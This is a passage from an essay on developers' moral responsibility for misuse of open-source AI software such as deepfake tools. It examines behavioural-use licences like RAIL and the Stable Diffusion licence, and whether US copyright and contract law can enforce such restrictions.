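This excuse has some merit. Someone who invents a general method can't foresee most of its uses, which reduces their blame on nearly any account of responsibility. It is also reasonable to leave a task to a colleague who has agreed to do it, but the translation engineer had no such agreement. He assumed that whoever came next would know what to do, and if everyone in the chain assumes this, nobody checks the translations. The excuse works only if somebody has accepted the task and has the information and authority to carry it out. In several of the companies, teams passed their ethics assessments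 to contractors who had little information or authority.

Developers also know less about their users as they seek more of them. One participant knew all his current clients, but expected to lose track once his company released its software publicly and had perhaps 10,000 clients. That growth would limit what he could know, but the company chose to grow in that way.

Makers of general tools sometimes have more power to limit misuse than they think. One team had software for face detection, which finds faces in a picture. The team could not foresee every use of the software, but one obvious use was face recognition, which identifies whose faces they are. The team therefore removed parts that would have made the software too easy to adapt for recognition. People could still train a recognition model themselves, but they would have to do more work.

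### Limited control and the choice of licence

The leaders of the deepfake project were right that they could no longer stop anyone from running their program, and they don't deserve blame for failing to do something impossible. But the leader who lamented this had helped choose the licence. The current leaders had rewritten the code before they applied the GPL to it, so they had an unusually good chance to consider the terms.

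Widder and colleagues found that members treated Freedom 0 as a fact about open source and hardly noticed that somebody had chosen it. GitHub encourages this attitude in its guide to choosing a licence, which offers only licences that protect Freedom 0 and warns that businesses and experienced developers avoid projects without one. A beginner who follows that advice has a fair excuse for not considering alternatives. People who join a project later have a better excuse, since they had no say in the licence, though they can still decide whether to work on the project.

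A developer with too little control to stop a particular misuse today may still have been wrong to release the software, or to release it on those terms. Some developers defend Freedom 0 on principle, which is a different argument from saying they had no choice.

### The neutral tool

The comparisons with paint and Photoshop depend on the claim that tools are morally neutral, so that only their users deserve praise or blame. Heyndels (2023) points out in *Technology and Neutrality* that developers can use this claim to evade responsibility. Few philosophers have defended it at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, who argued in 2014 that artefacts can't embody moral values because we can't identify such values empirically from the artefacts. He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act, and a hammer does not endorse anything.

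Heyndels replies that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness, and not their endorsement of it. If values were endorsements, then by definition no object could contain one, and Pitt would have assumed what he set out to prove. Heyndels also argues that a purely physical description of an artefact leaves out the purpose people made it for, which is what makes it an artefact. We can find out what an object is for, and from that we can often identify the values behind it.

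The most famous example of a value built into an object comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980). About two hundred overpasses on Long Island are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built that way to make places harder to reach by public transport. Later writers have disputed the history. Heyndels notes that this matters less than it seems, because Pitt claims that artefacts cannot embody values at all, and even a hypothetical bridge of this kind would refute that claim.

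Even so, the example does little to settle the responsibility of the deepfake developers. On Winner's account, Moses wanted the effect that the bridges had, whereas misuse is by definition use the developer did not intend. The bridges are a good parallel to an app designed to undress women in photographs, but not to a program written for parody and film effects.

The philosopher Bruno Latour argued that an object's design contains a kind of script, which encourages some actions and makes others harder. This argument doesn't depend on bad intentions. *A Philosophy of Gun Violence* (2022) quotes him as saying, "You are different with a gun in your hand", and adding that the gun is different too.

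A face-swapping program encourages people to put someone into a video they were never in, whereas paint doesn't encourage any particular picture. People can do something similar with Photoshop, but it takes far more skill and time.

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, explains why skill and time matter. He defines the neutrality thesis as the claim that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have preferences that deserve condemnation, or if decent users act in ignorance. His counterexamples involve decent people who know what they are doing. For instance, industrial fishing equipment gives each crew a reason to catch more than its share, and together the crews destroy the fishery.

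Men who make sexual videos of their classmates are not decent people in this sense, so the fishing example doesn't cover them. But Morrow also suggests how to model people who have bad desires and some reluctance to act on them. An invention reduces the money, time or effort needed to do something. Suppose a man values a video at 10, his conscience counts for 5 against it, and the work of making it counts for 8 against it. The total is −3, so he doesn't make it. If a new program reduces the work to 2, the total is +3 and he does, although his desires and conscience haven't changed.

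The neutral tool argument is right that the user is to blame, but the developer may be to blame too. Morrow is cautious about what inventors owe, because the effects of an invention are very hard to predict and penalties for unforeseen misuse would discourage useful work. Those are good reasons to be lenient with the inventor of a general method. They are much weaker reasons to be lenient with someone who releases a face-swapping program now, when the main form of abuse is well known.

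### "If I don't, someone else will"

The excuse that a competitor would do the same work anyway is the most serious, because it is sometimes true. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). The paper begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that another scientist would otherwise take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer could make the same argument.

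Glover can't simply dismiss the excuse, because he thinks consequences decide whether an act is right. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, he holds that an act that would really make no difference isn't wrong. He tries to show that fewer acts make no difference than people think.

An act can make a difference too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit took one bowl, each would plainly harm one villager. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry. Glover concludes that if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it, and calls this the principle of divisibility. The principle also applies to a contributor who makes a deepfake program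 slightly faster. The fraction measures the harm each act adds, but people need not divide the blame in the same way.

In other cases, someone else really would do the same thing. Glover doesn't think the common reply, "What if everyone reasoned like that?", helps here, because a full description of the act includes the fact that a replacement is waiting, and the answer is then the same as before. He looks instead at side effects. A scientist who refuses a job that someone else would take can do more useful research, makes the work slightly less respectable and can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Small effects like these can also grow, as when a party that loses votes looks hopeless and loses more. The same may well be true of volunteer projects, since people prefer to join active ones.

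Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough reason to refuse the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking it. Few hobbyist developers are in that position, because they can stop without losing an income.

The excuse also leaves out when the other person would act and how well their version would work. Suppose a face-swapping program leads to 40 abusive videos a month, and another group is certain to publish an equally good one in six months. Releasing now adds 6 × 40 = 240 videos, after which the monthly number is what it would have been anyway. Over five years, there are 2,400 videos instead of 2,160, so nine tenths of the harm would have happened without the earlier release.

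The extra harm depends heavily on whether someone else is certain to publish such a program. If there is a one in five chance that nobody else will do so within the five years, the expected number of extra videos is (0.8 × 240) + (0.2 × 2,400) = 672. A developer who is fairly sure that someone else would publish one may still be responsible for substantial extra harm.

Suppose that a rival program already exists but takes 20 hours to learn, while the new one takes two. Of 1,000 people tempted to make an abusive video, 50 would persist for 20 hours and 300 for two. The new program adds 250 abusers, even though all of them could have used the old one. The leader's remark about the election is therefore more convincing than the same remark about pornography, because a political group with a plan and a budget would probably have found another program, while a bored teenager might have given up.

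Hired killers can't excuse a murder by saying that someone else would have done it, because they intend the death. Developers are more often at fault for being careless about risk, so it matters how much risk a release adds. If a developer has good evidence that it adds very little, the same excuse reduces the blame considerably. The deepfake developers had noticed that competitors existed, but this is much weaker evidence, and estimating the added risk properly takes more work.

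### What open code reveals

Some developers argue that openness protects people because anyone can inspect the code. One member of the deepfake project recalled a closed-source face-swapping app whose author had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Open code makes hidden programs like this easier to find. It also shows who wrote each line, so other contributors can hold them accountable.

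This is a good argument about faults, but it fails for use-based harm. Reading the code shows what the program can do, but not who is running it or whose face they have chosen. Widder and colleagues add that openness also helps abusers, who can learn the techniques and use the software without building it.

Other members hoped that people would learn not to trust videos once deepfakes were common. That might help against fake news, but it would do little for a woman in a pornographic video, who can be humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake. Some thought the results were too crude to fool anyone, but the leaders were working to make them more realistic.

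The project had one source of information about how people used the software: crash reports that users could send to the developers. One leader sometimes learned from these reports that people were making pornography, though he tried not to read that part. He accepted that one could argue for banning those users, but he found the reports useful for improving the software.

His conduct is harder to defend than the project's other compromises. A ban would have denied these users further help, in line with the project's own policy, though they would have kept the program. He may also have helped them finish their videos by fixing the crash. In his defence, the repair helped everyone else too, and a crash report may not show whether the person in a video had consented, but he could no longer say that he had no way of knowing.

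## Licences that forbid named uses

Authors have been writing exceptions into software licences for decades, though the deepfake project's leaders treated their free licence as leaving them no choice. During apartheid, the University of California, Berkeley, barred the South African police from using SPICE, its circuit simulation program. Bruce Perens recounts in *When Licenses Discriminate* that the ban still applied after apartheid ended, when Black and white officers had the same duties and powers. People who wanted to distribute SPICE as free software could not get the university to change it. Perens later wrote the Open Source Definition, and the SPICE licence is one reason it contains clauses 5 and 6, which ban discrimination.

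A behavioural-use clause bans named uses, whoever the user is, whereas Berkeley had banned a user. An early and famous example is Douglas Crockford's licence for JSON, a format in which servers and web pages exchange data. It copies a permissive licence and adds one line: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The line barely specifies which uses it bans, and as Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, most people can convince themselves that they are not doing evil. It mainly caused trouble for people who meant no harm. According to the blog post *Good, not evil*, Google turned away a project based on code under this licence because the licence did not meet Google's standards for open source.

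The next attempt was the Hippocratic License, which forbids using a program to abuse the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote it after a dispute over the software company Chef convinced her that authors had too little say over how others use their work. In 2019 the writer Shanley Kane had revealed that Chef had a $100,000 contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, had deleted his own open source code in protest. Hunter (2020), in *Is Your Open-Source Code Fueling Human Rights Abuses?*, reports that Ehmke meant the first version of the licence as a "lightning rod" for debate and did not expect anyone to adopt it. A working group then revised it with lawyers. In 2020 Ehmke and an ally, Tobie Langel, stood for the board of the Open Source Initiative on this platform. Neither won, but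 together they had the support of 35 percent of voters.

### From software to models

The RAIL (Responsible AI License) Initiative, founded in 2019, brought use restrictions to machine learning licences. The first RAIL licences covered source code and finished applications. Contractor and colleagues, most of whom belong to the initiative, argue that companies' ethical guidelines are not enforceable and that legislation is slow, whereas any developer can attach a licence today. They also show how to turn a guideline into a licence clause. For example, the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for AI, opposes imitating people's appearance to damage their reputation, and the matching clause forbids the licensee to do that.

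Some of the sample clauses guard against faults in the software rather than misuse. They would forbid using a weather model outside the northeastern United States, because its training data came from there. They would also forbid the well-intentioned use of an image captioner to identify things for people with impaired sight, because it might misdescribe a dangerous scene. A better captioner would remove the reason for that ban, whereas a ban on using face-swapping software for impersonation becomes more pressing as the software improves.

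In 2022 BigScience, an open research collaboration, released the language model BLOOM under a RAIL licence it had written with the RAIL Initiative. The restrictions covered the model but not the code, which the project had obtained on open source terms. According to the initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, BigScience then turned the BLOOM licence into a general one, and the makers of Stable Diffusion adapted the BLOOM licence for their image generator.

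The RAIL Initiative proposed a naming scheme in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* because there were so many variants of the licences. "Open" means the software is free of charge and recipients may relicense it if they keep the restrictions. A final letter shows what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. So an OpenRAIL-M licence gives away a model and forbids some uses of it.

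Meta released Llama 2, its 2023 language model, under its own licence instead of using the scheme. A separate acceptable use policy lists the forbidden uses. The licence also limits commercial use by some companies, which has more to do with competition than with preventing harm.

### The Stable Diffusion licence, clause by clause

The *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for Stable Diffusion, carries the copyright notice of Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and other contributors. It can be read in ten minutes, and most OpenRAIL-M licences have the same structure.

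Each contributor grants the recipient a free, worldwide, "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, distribute and sublicense the model, its derivatives and the accompanying code. These terms are as generous as those of a permissive open source licence, and recipients can charge for what they build. A similar patent licence ends if the recipient sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent.

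Paragraph 5 forbids the uses listed in an eleven-entry attachment. The first entry bans any use that breaks an applicable law. Several ban use for bad purposes, such as exploiting minors, harassing people, or spreading verifiably false information to harm others. A few ban use in whole fields whatever the purpose, such as giving medical advice and interpreting medical results, or producing information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes.

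The Stable Diffusion licence lacks two of the thirteen entries in the general licence that BigScience (2022) published, dated four days earlier. Both omissions are odd for an image generator. One of the missing entries forbids impersonating people without their consent, with deepfakes as the example, and the other forbids publishing machine-made content without disclosing that a machine made it. A man who posts a fake nude picture of a colleague still breaks the Stable Diffusion licence's ban on harassment, and in many places the law, but he may well break neither if he makes the picture and keeps it to himself.

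Stable Diffusion's licence defines derivatives to include fine-tuned copies of the model and separate models trained on its outputs to perform similarly. The second technique, called distillation, copies none of the original weights.

The flow-down clause requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative, or offers it over the internet, to include the same restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the next person. They must also notify users of the restrictions, give recipients a copy of the licence, and mark the files they changed. Otherwise, they can choose their own terms.

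The lawyer Kyle Mitchell observes in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) that this clause obliges people to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and that it does not specify who could do so. Suppose BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the company's version to harass Mitchell online. Mitchell could not tell from the text whether he, BigScience or the company could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. He sketches a stronger licence that would require companies to enforce the restrictions, report suspected violations up the licensing chain and let victims enforce the terms themselves. Letting victims enforce the terms would give some standing to the woman in the deepfake video, whom Pols's account left out.

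The licensors claim no rights in the images people make, but they hold the user "accountable" for the images and for what happens to them later. A separate paragraph excludes the contributors' liability for damages as far as the law allows. Nissenbaum criticised much the same arrangement in ordinary software licences.

Stable Diffusion's licensors reserve the right to restrict a violator's use remotely and to update the model, and users must make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version. This could work on a hosted service, but someone with a downloaded copy can leave the computer offline, so the licensors can't exercise this right in practice over most users.

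No clause ends the copyright licence when somebody breaks the restrictions. The only termination clause applies to patent lawsuits, and it ends only the patent licence. However, the copyright grant is "subject to" the other terms, so a licensor could argue that the licence never covered a forbidden use, though a court might not accept this.

### A portrait app

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on studio portraits and sells a phone app that makes profile pictures. A customer uses it to make a humiliating picture of a former colleague and emails the picture to a friend, who posts it.

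The licence binds the developer most tightly. She may charge for the app, keep her training pictures private and write her own terms of service, but those terms must include all eleven restrictions, and she must tell customers that the restrictions apply. She would breach the licence by leaving out the ban on medical advice, even if it seems irrelevant to a portrait app. If the model runs on customers' phones, they receive the weights, so she must also give them a copy of the licence. If it runs on her servers, they receive only pictures, but the licence counts hosting as distribution, so her terms must still include the restrictions.

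It is less clear whether the licence binds the customer. It defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model inside a finished application, which on its face binds him directly to the makers of Stable Diffusion. But he has probably never seen their licence, and people are not usually bound by contracts they had no chance to read. The developer's own terms are more likely to bind him, if she had him agree to them. In that case, he broke them by harassing his colleague. Mitchell notes that the licence obliges her to require users to "comply" with the restrictions but does not plainly oblige her to have them "agree", the word lawyers associate with a contract.

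The friend has never used the model or agreed to its licence. One sentence of the licence forbids any use of the output that breaks its terms, as if it covered everybody, but the agreement is only between the licensors and "You". The friend therefore has not broken the licence by posting the picture, though he may have broken the law.

SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, written to help people comply, also treats generated images as separate from the model licence. It adds that the user owns the copyright in them, which goes further than the licence, where the licensors only give up their own claim. Whether anybody owns copyright in a generated image depends on national law.

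If the friend collected thousands of the app's pictures and used them to train an imitation, the imitation would fit the licence's definition of a derivative, but he would still not have agreed to any terms.

### The free software objection

Stallman thinks use restrictions are useless and wrong. His first example is a licence that forbids using the software for torture, a ban few readers would oppose. He argues that it would fail because authors enforce licences through the state's courts, and a state that practises torture will ignore the ban or find a reason to dismiss the case.

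Stallman expects people to disagree about which private activities to ban. The animal rights group PETA proposed a licence that forbids using software to cause pain to animals with a spine, whereas Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. If every author added a list of banned uses, a system built from hundreds of components would carry hundreds of lists. Users would have to check them before each new task, and Stallman expects most would switch to proprietary software instead.

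This is a strong argument against letting the developer of each program in an operating system write a separate list of restrictions. It is weaker against a standard list attached to a single model, since ten models with the same eleven restrictions are no harder to check than one. But the lists have not stayed standard. Two OpenRAIL-M texts written in the same week differ on deepfakes, and Meta wrote its own policy.

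Stallman argues on moral grounds that developers should not be able to use a licence to restrict what people do with their software. He says nobody would accept a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write, even though people use pens to write orders for torture. He applies the same reasoning to text editors and compilers, where it is persuasive, but it is less persuasive for a program with one predictable and common abuse. He accepts that developers may leave out features they dislike, so he objects only to control through legal terms, which users can't remove as they can remove a limit in the code.

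The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source excludes such licences. The organisation's FAQ includes a question about stopping "evil people", with the answer "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." On the organisation's mailing list, Ehmke objected that she could not think of any modern example where evil people enjoy the same full rights as the rest of a community. Nelson (2020), in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, replied that they still have freedom of speech under the First Amendment. That amendment restrains the government, though, and does not oblige a programmer to offer software to everyone on the same terms.

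The Open Source Initiative makes a better argument in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which is that nobody knows in advance how valuable a use will be. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Llama 2's policy forbids some work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure that could be highly beneficial. Even a rule to obey the law causes trouble where laws conflict or are unjust. For example, a dissident who uses Stable Diffusion to draw a cartoon that the local government has banned violates the first use restriction in the model's licence.

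These are reasons to write restrictions narrowly. The definition of open source determines whether authors may call a restricted licence open source, but it doesn't determine whether they should use one.

The Free Software Foundation went further in April 2026 and called RAIL licences unethical as well as nonfree. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation complained that they do not require developers to publish the training data, settings and source code that people need to control their own computing. That is true, but the MIT licence, a permissive licence that the free software movement accepts, doesn't require publishing source code either. The foundation prefers strong copyleft licences, which keep modified versions free but would not have helped the colleague in the portrait app's picture. It would entrust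 copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce them.

### Vague terms and lawful work

Lawyers complain, more practically, that careful people cannot tell what the restrictions allow. The medical entry in the OpenRAIL lists has no exception for doctors. A hospital that builds a chatbot on BLOOM to explain test results to patients would breach the clause, however well it tested the system. A police artist who uses Stable Diffusion to show how a missing child might look ten years later is arguably producing information for law enforcement, which another entry forbids. The drafters may have been thinking of predictions about who will commit crimes, since that entry gives them as an example, but its wording is much wider.

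Kate Downing, a lawyer who has analysed the RAIL licences, suggested that their vague wording might make the restrictions legally worthless. *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (Mitchell, 2023) disputes this. Even if Mitchell is right, vague terms can discourage use long before anyone goes to court, because a company's lawyers may advise against the software.

Kevin Fleming, who worked in the technology office of the financial data company Bloomberg, said banks would never use software under the Hippocratic License if they had to promise not to do anything the UN would classify as a human rights violation. He said they did not want to violate anyone's rights, but could not take the legal risk. Ehmke answered that she did not want her software used by a bank that was scared to make that promise.

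Perens called the licence's terms too slippery, and Ehmke replied that she was concerned with extremes and that there was "nothing slippery" about the Universal Declaration. But the Declaration covers paid holidays as well as slavery and torture, so a bank's lawyer could reasonably ask whether a client's holiday policy would put the bank in breach. A licence that named a few extreme abuses would fit Ehmke's stated aim better.

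Companies' lawyers had struggled to match the OpenRAIL wording to restrictions in their existing contracts, and the flow-down clause could force companies to rewrite those contracts. BigCode, an open research project on models that write code, redrafted the licence to try to solve these problems. The OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) describes how the project tested clauses against real commercial contracts and then let companies put the restrictions in their own words. The new licence also requires anyone who passes on the model to include its model card, a document that describes intended uses and known limits, and anyone who changes the model to supply a card at least as good. Pols would probably approve of this requirement, since it puts into a licence the duty to explain an artefact to whoever receives it.

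### Who reads a licence

Ehmke's main reply to the charge that these licences are useless is that she thinks misuse by companies is a more pressing concern than misuse by anonymous users, who may well ignore a licence. She told Widder, who interviewed the deepfake developers and raised the problem with her for Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, that "these companies and their lawyers care very much about what a license says". Widder's own experience with technology companies' lawyers confirmed this. Contractor and colleagues likewise expect organisations to police themselves, because their lawyers review the licence of every tool and want to avoid litigation.

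Widder compares licences to computer security, where no measure stops every attack and defenders deal with the most likely and most harmful ones first. On this view, a licence that makes some misuse less convenient is worth having even if it has no effect on other misuse.

The reply works for cases like the one that prompted the Hippocratic License, since Chef was a company with lawyers and a contract, but it offers almost no answer to the deepfake case. As Fleming's banks show, licence restrictions can also deter the most cautious readers even when their purpose is innocent, while the man making pictures of his colleague never reads the licence. Ehmke can accept this because she does not measure success by how many people adopt a project. A developer who wants hospitals and banks to use a model can accept it less easily.

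### What developers chose in 2025

Companies that released large models restricted their use at first, then took different approaches. By July 2024, Stability AI had moved to its own community licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (May 2025) lists Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma models and many from the Chinese company DeepSeek as having use restrictions. It also cites PEReN, a French government centre that serves digital regulators, which prefers very open models whose licences rule out unethical use.

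Meta kept its policy and added further restrictions. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* criticises the Llama 3 licences for keeping all the earlier restrictions and also excluding people in the European Union. A post on the organisation's forum points to a similar exclusion in the licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025. That exclusion applies to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

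DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 came with a list of forbidden uses. A month later, the company released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, under the MIT licence, which has no such list. Alibaba chose the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence for its Qwen3 models in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The notable change in 2025 was therefore towards permissive licences, with Meta the clearest exception.

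A permissive licence does not forbid particular uses, so a hospital's lawyers do not have to decide what counts as medical advice. But a developer who learns of an abusive use cannot claim that it breaches the licence, and has to rely on the general law or on any safeguards in the model.

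## Whether use restrictions can be enforced in court

Whether a court would enforce a licence's ban on abusive uses depends first on what the developer owns. A licence is permission to do something that the law would otherwise let an owner prevent. US copyright law gives the owner of a program exclusive rights to copy, adapt and distribute it, so the owner can attach terms to its permission. If nobody owns a thing, people can copy it without permission, and a licence gives them nothing they didn't already have.

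In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the computer scientist Henderson and the law professor Lemley think that the makers of AI models are in much the same position as a dictionary publisher would be if it forbade readers to use the dictionary's words in ways it disliked. Readers may have learned the words from the dictionary, but the publisher doesn't own them.

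### Conditions and covenants

Breaking a licence is not always copyright infringement, even when it is clear who owns the copyright. US courts distinguish two kinds of licence term. A condition limits the permission itself, so a person who breaks it is copying without permission. A covenant is a promise the user makes in return for permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

Owners much prefer to sue for infringement. Judge Callahan (2010), in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, gives most of the reasons:

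| | Breaking a condition | Breaking a covenant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Copyright infringement | Breach of contract |
| Whom the owner can sue | Any infringer, including people who never dealt with the owner | People who agreed to the contract |
| Money | The owner's loss and the infringer's profits, or up to $150,000 per work | Usually the owner's actual loss |
| Other remedies | Court orders, seizure of copies, legal costs | An early court order is harder to get |

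The distinction decided a case about software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed the open source project that wrote the software, and its licence let anyone copy, change and distribute the files on certain terms. A competitor, Katzer, put some of the files into a commercial product. According to Stanford CIS (2008), a law and technology centre, Katzer left out the licensing information and the description of changes that the licence required. A trial court in California thought the licence was so broad that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract. It refused to order Katzer to stop while the case went on, because a breach of contract creates no presumption of harm that money can't repair.

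In 2008 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases, overturned that decision. The licence granted rights "provided that" users met its terms, and according to the legal blog Filewrapper, this phrase creates a condition under California contract law. The court also recognised that a programmer who charges nothing can still have economic interests, such as reputation and free improvements from others. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Jacobsen was likely to win.

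*MDY v. Blizzard* had the opposite outcome. Michael Donnelly's company, MDY, sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft* for its users. Blizzard, which makes the game, banned such bots in its terms of use, which every player had to accept. By September 2008, MDY had sold 120,000 Glider licences for $3.5 million, and Blizzard was spending $940,000 a year on responding to complaints about bots. A trial court entered judgment against MDY for $6.5 million.

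Playing the game copies its software into the computer's working memory. Blizzard argued that players who used a bot had no permission to make that copy, so they infringed its copyright with MDY's help. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. It held that the ban was a covenant because nothing in the terms made permission to play depend on obeying it.

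Better drafting would not have solved Blizzard's problem, because the court also held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term has a "nexus", or connection, with one of the owner's exclusive rights. Callahan borrows an example from an earlier case, in which a licence lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe the copyright, but reading those pages would break only the contract, because copyright gives nobody an exclusive right over reading. Callahan reasons that without this rule, software companies could turn any conduct they disliked into infringement. The opinion leaves room for one exception, when users fail to pay.

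This makes behavioural-use clauses harder to enforce. The Stable Diffusion licence makes its copyright grant "subject to" its other terms, which might be enough to create a condition. But Callahan gives Blizzard's rule against disrupting other people's games as an example of a mere covenant. A player might break that rule by harassing someone with messages, and a person who harasses a colleague with a generated picture is in nearly the same position.

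The licence's flow-down clause, by contrast, governs distribution, which is an exclusive right, and resembles the terms that Katzer broke. A developer may therefore have a stronger case against someone who republishes a model without its restrictions than against someone who uses it for abuse. Limits on adapting a model also have the necessary connection to an exclusive right. Callahan cites a case in which a builder used an architect's plans for a project outside the licence, and the architect was likely to prove infringement. By analogy, a licence that allowed fine-tuning only for certain purposes might pass the test. But all these claims require a copyright in the model.

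### Whether anyone owns model weights

Copyright normally protects source code, including the code that trains and runs a model, because people write it. Henderson and Lemley don't think this helps developers much, since the software needed to run a model is fairly simple and users can swap it for another program. Users want the weights, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers them.

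Their first reason is that weights may have no human author. The US Copyright Office requires a person to have had "creative control" over a work. Its 2023 guidance compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the user says what they want and the machine determines how to produce it. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning may apply to training, since developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Federal courts in Washington have upheld the Office's refusal to register works generated solely by machines, and the Supreme Court had declined to intervene as of March 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and copyright* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Those rulings did not concern weights, but they make the human-authorship requirement hard to avoid.

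Their second reason is that copyright does not protect procedures, systems or methods of operation. A computer uses the weights to turn a request into an answer, so a court could treat them as purely functional.

The best argument that copyright protects model weights compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copying object code wholesale infringes copyright, even though the code is functional and almost nobody can read it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likens weights to object code because both instruct machines rather than people, although it makes the comparison in an argument about free speech. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

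That is a good reply, though perhaps not a decisive one. Photographers don't place each speck of an image either, and in 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph. A developer could argue that choosing the data, writing sample answers and retraining the model until it behaves as intended is similarly creative. But most of this work shapes what the model does, which makes it harder to answer the objection that weights are functional.

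Other arguments for protecting weights concern the US requirement that a copyrighted work be "fixed" in some lasting form. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that weights meet this requirement because they are stable files on a disk. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US statute doesn't specify whether weights are a copy of anything, but accepts that a work may be fixed in them if people can reliably reproduce it from them. Both papers discuss works that a model has absorbed from its training data, most of which belong to other people, and neither shows that the weights themselves have an author.

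A developer could try to gain a copyright claim against people who copy a model's weights by making the model memorise a text the developer owns. Anyone who copied the weights would then also copy the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a company would argue this in court, because writers and artists are using the same theory to sue AI companies.

They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a database. The United States has no separate database right, and copyright protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. Taking whatever a program can scrape from the internet is unlikely to count as creative selection.

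Enforceability is also uncertain outside the United States. Henderson and Lemley cite Sancho McCann, who sees similar obstacles in Canadian law, and Begoña Gonzalez Otero, who makes much the same argument about the European Union. Developers may have a better argument in the United Kingdom, where the 1988 copyright act treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. That would address the lack of a human author, but a court would still have to accept that weights are a kind of work the act covers.

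Two European rulings have attracted more attention, but they concern whether a developer infringes other people's rights by training a model, not whether the developer owns the resulting model. London's High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, finding that the model's weights did not contain or reproduce copyrighted works. Within days, a Munich court held that a model reproduces a work if the work is memorised in its parameters. The Decoder describes the two decisions as directly contradictory.

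In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still found no settled precedent on whether model weights can be copyrighted, and considered them less likely than source code to qualify. If weights have no copyright, copyleft licences without use restrictions would also be unable to force people to share their modified models, a consequence Henderson and Lemley regret.

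### Claims in contract

A developer without a copyright can still sue someone for breaking an agreement. US courts readily find that an agreement exists. Most require only that a website give visitors reasonable notice of its terms, and people who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official sources have to click to accept the terms.

The next obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. State law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can do so even for material that has no copyright, because Congress left some things unprotected so that everyone could use them.

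US appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract's restrictions on copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit in Chicago held that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. Several other circuits follow that approach, but the Second Circuit in New York does not. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The Second Circuit rejected the claim in 2022 because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

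Judge William Alsup went further in a 2024 case in California, *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter, in breach of X's terms. X did not own the posts. Alsup held that if X could enforce such terms against hundreds of millions of people, it would have a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had created.

Henderson and Lemley think these cases threaten bans on training rival models far more than bans on harmful use. A ban on impersonating people protects privacy, and Alsup accepted that copyright law should not override state privacy laws. Courts may therefore find that such a term adds something that copyright lacks. They are less likely to enforce vague terms or terms closely tied to copying.

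Developers are unlikely to win under both copyright and contract law. A ban on harassment may survive preemption because it has little to do with copying, but it fails as a copyright condition under *MDY* for the same reason. That leaves the developer with a contract claim, which has weaker remedies.

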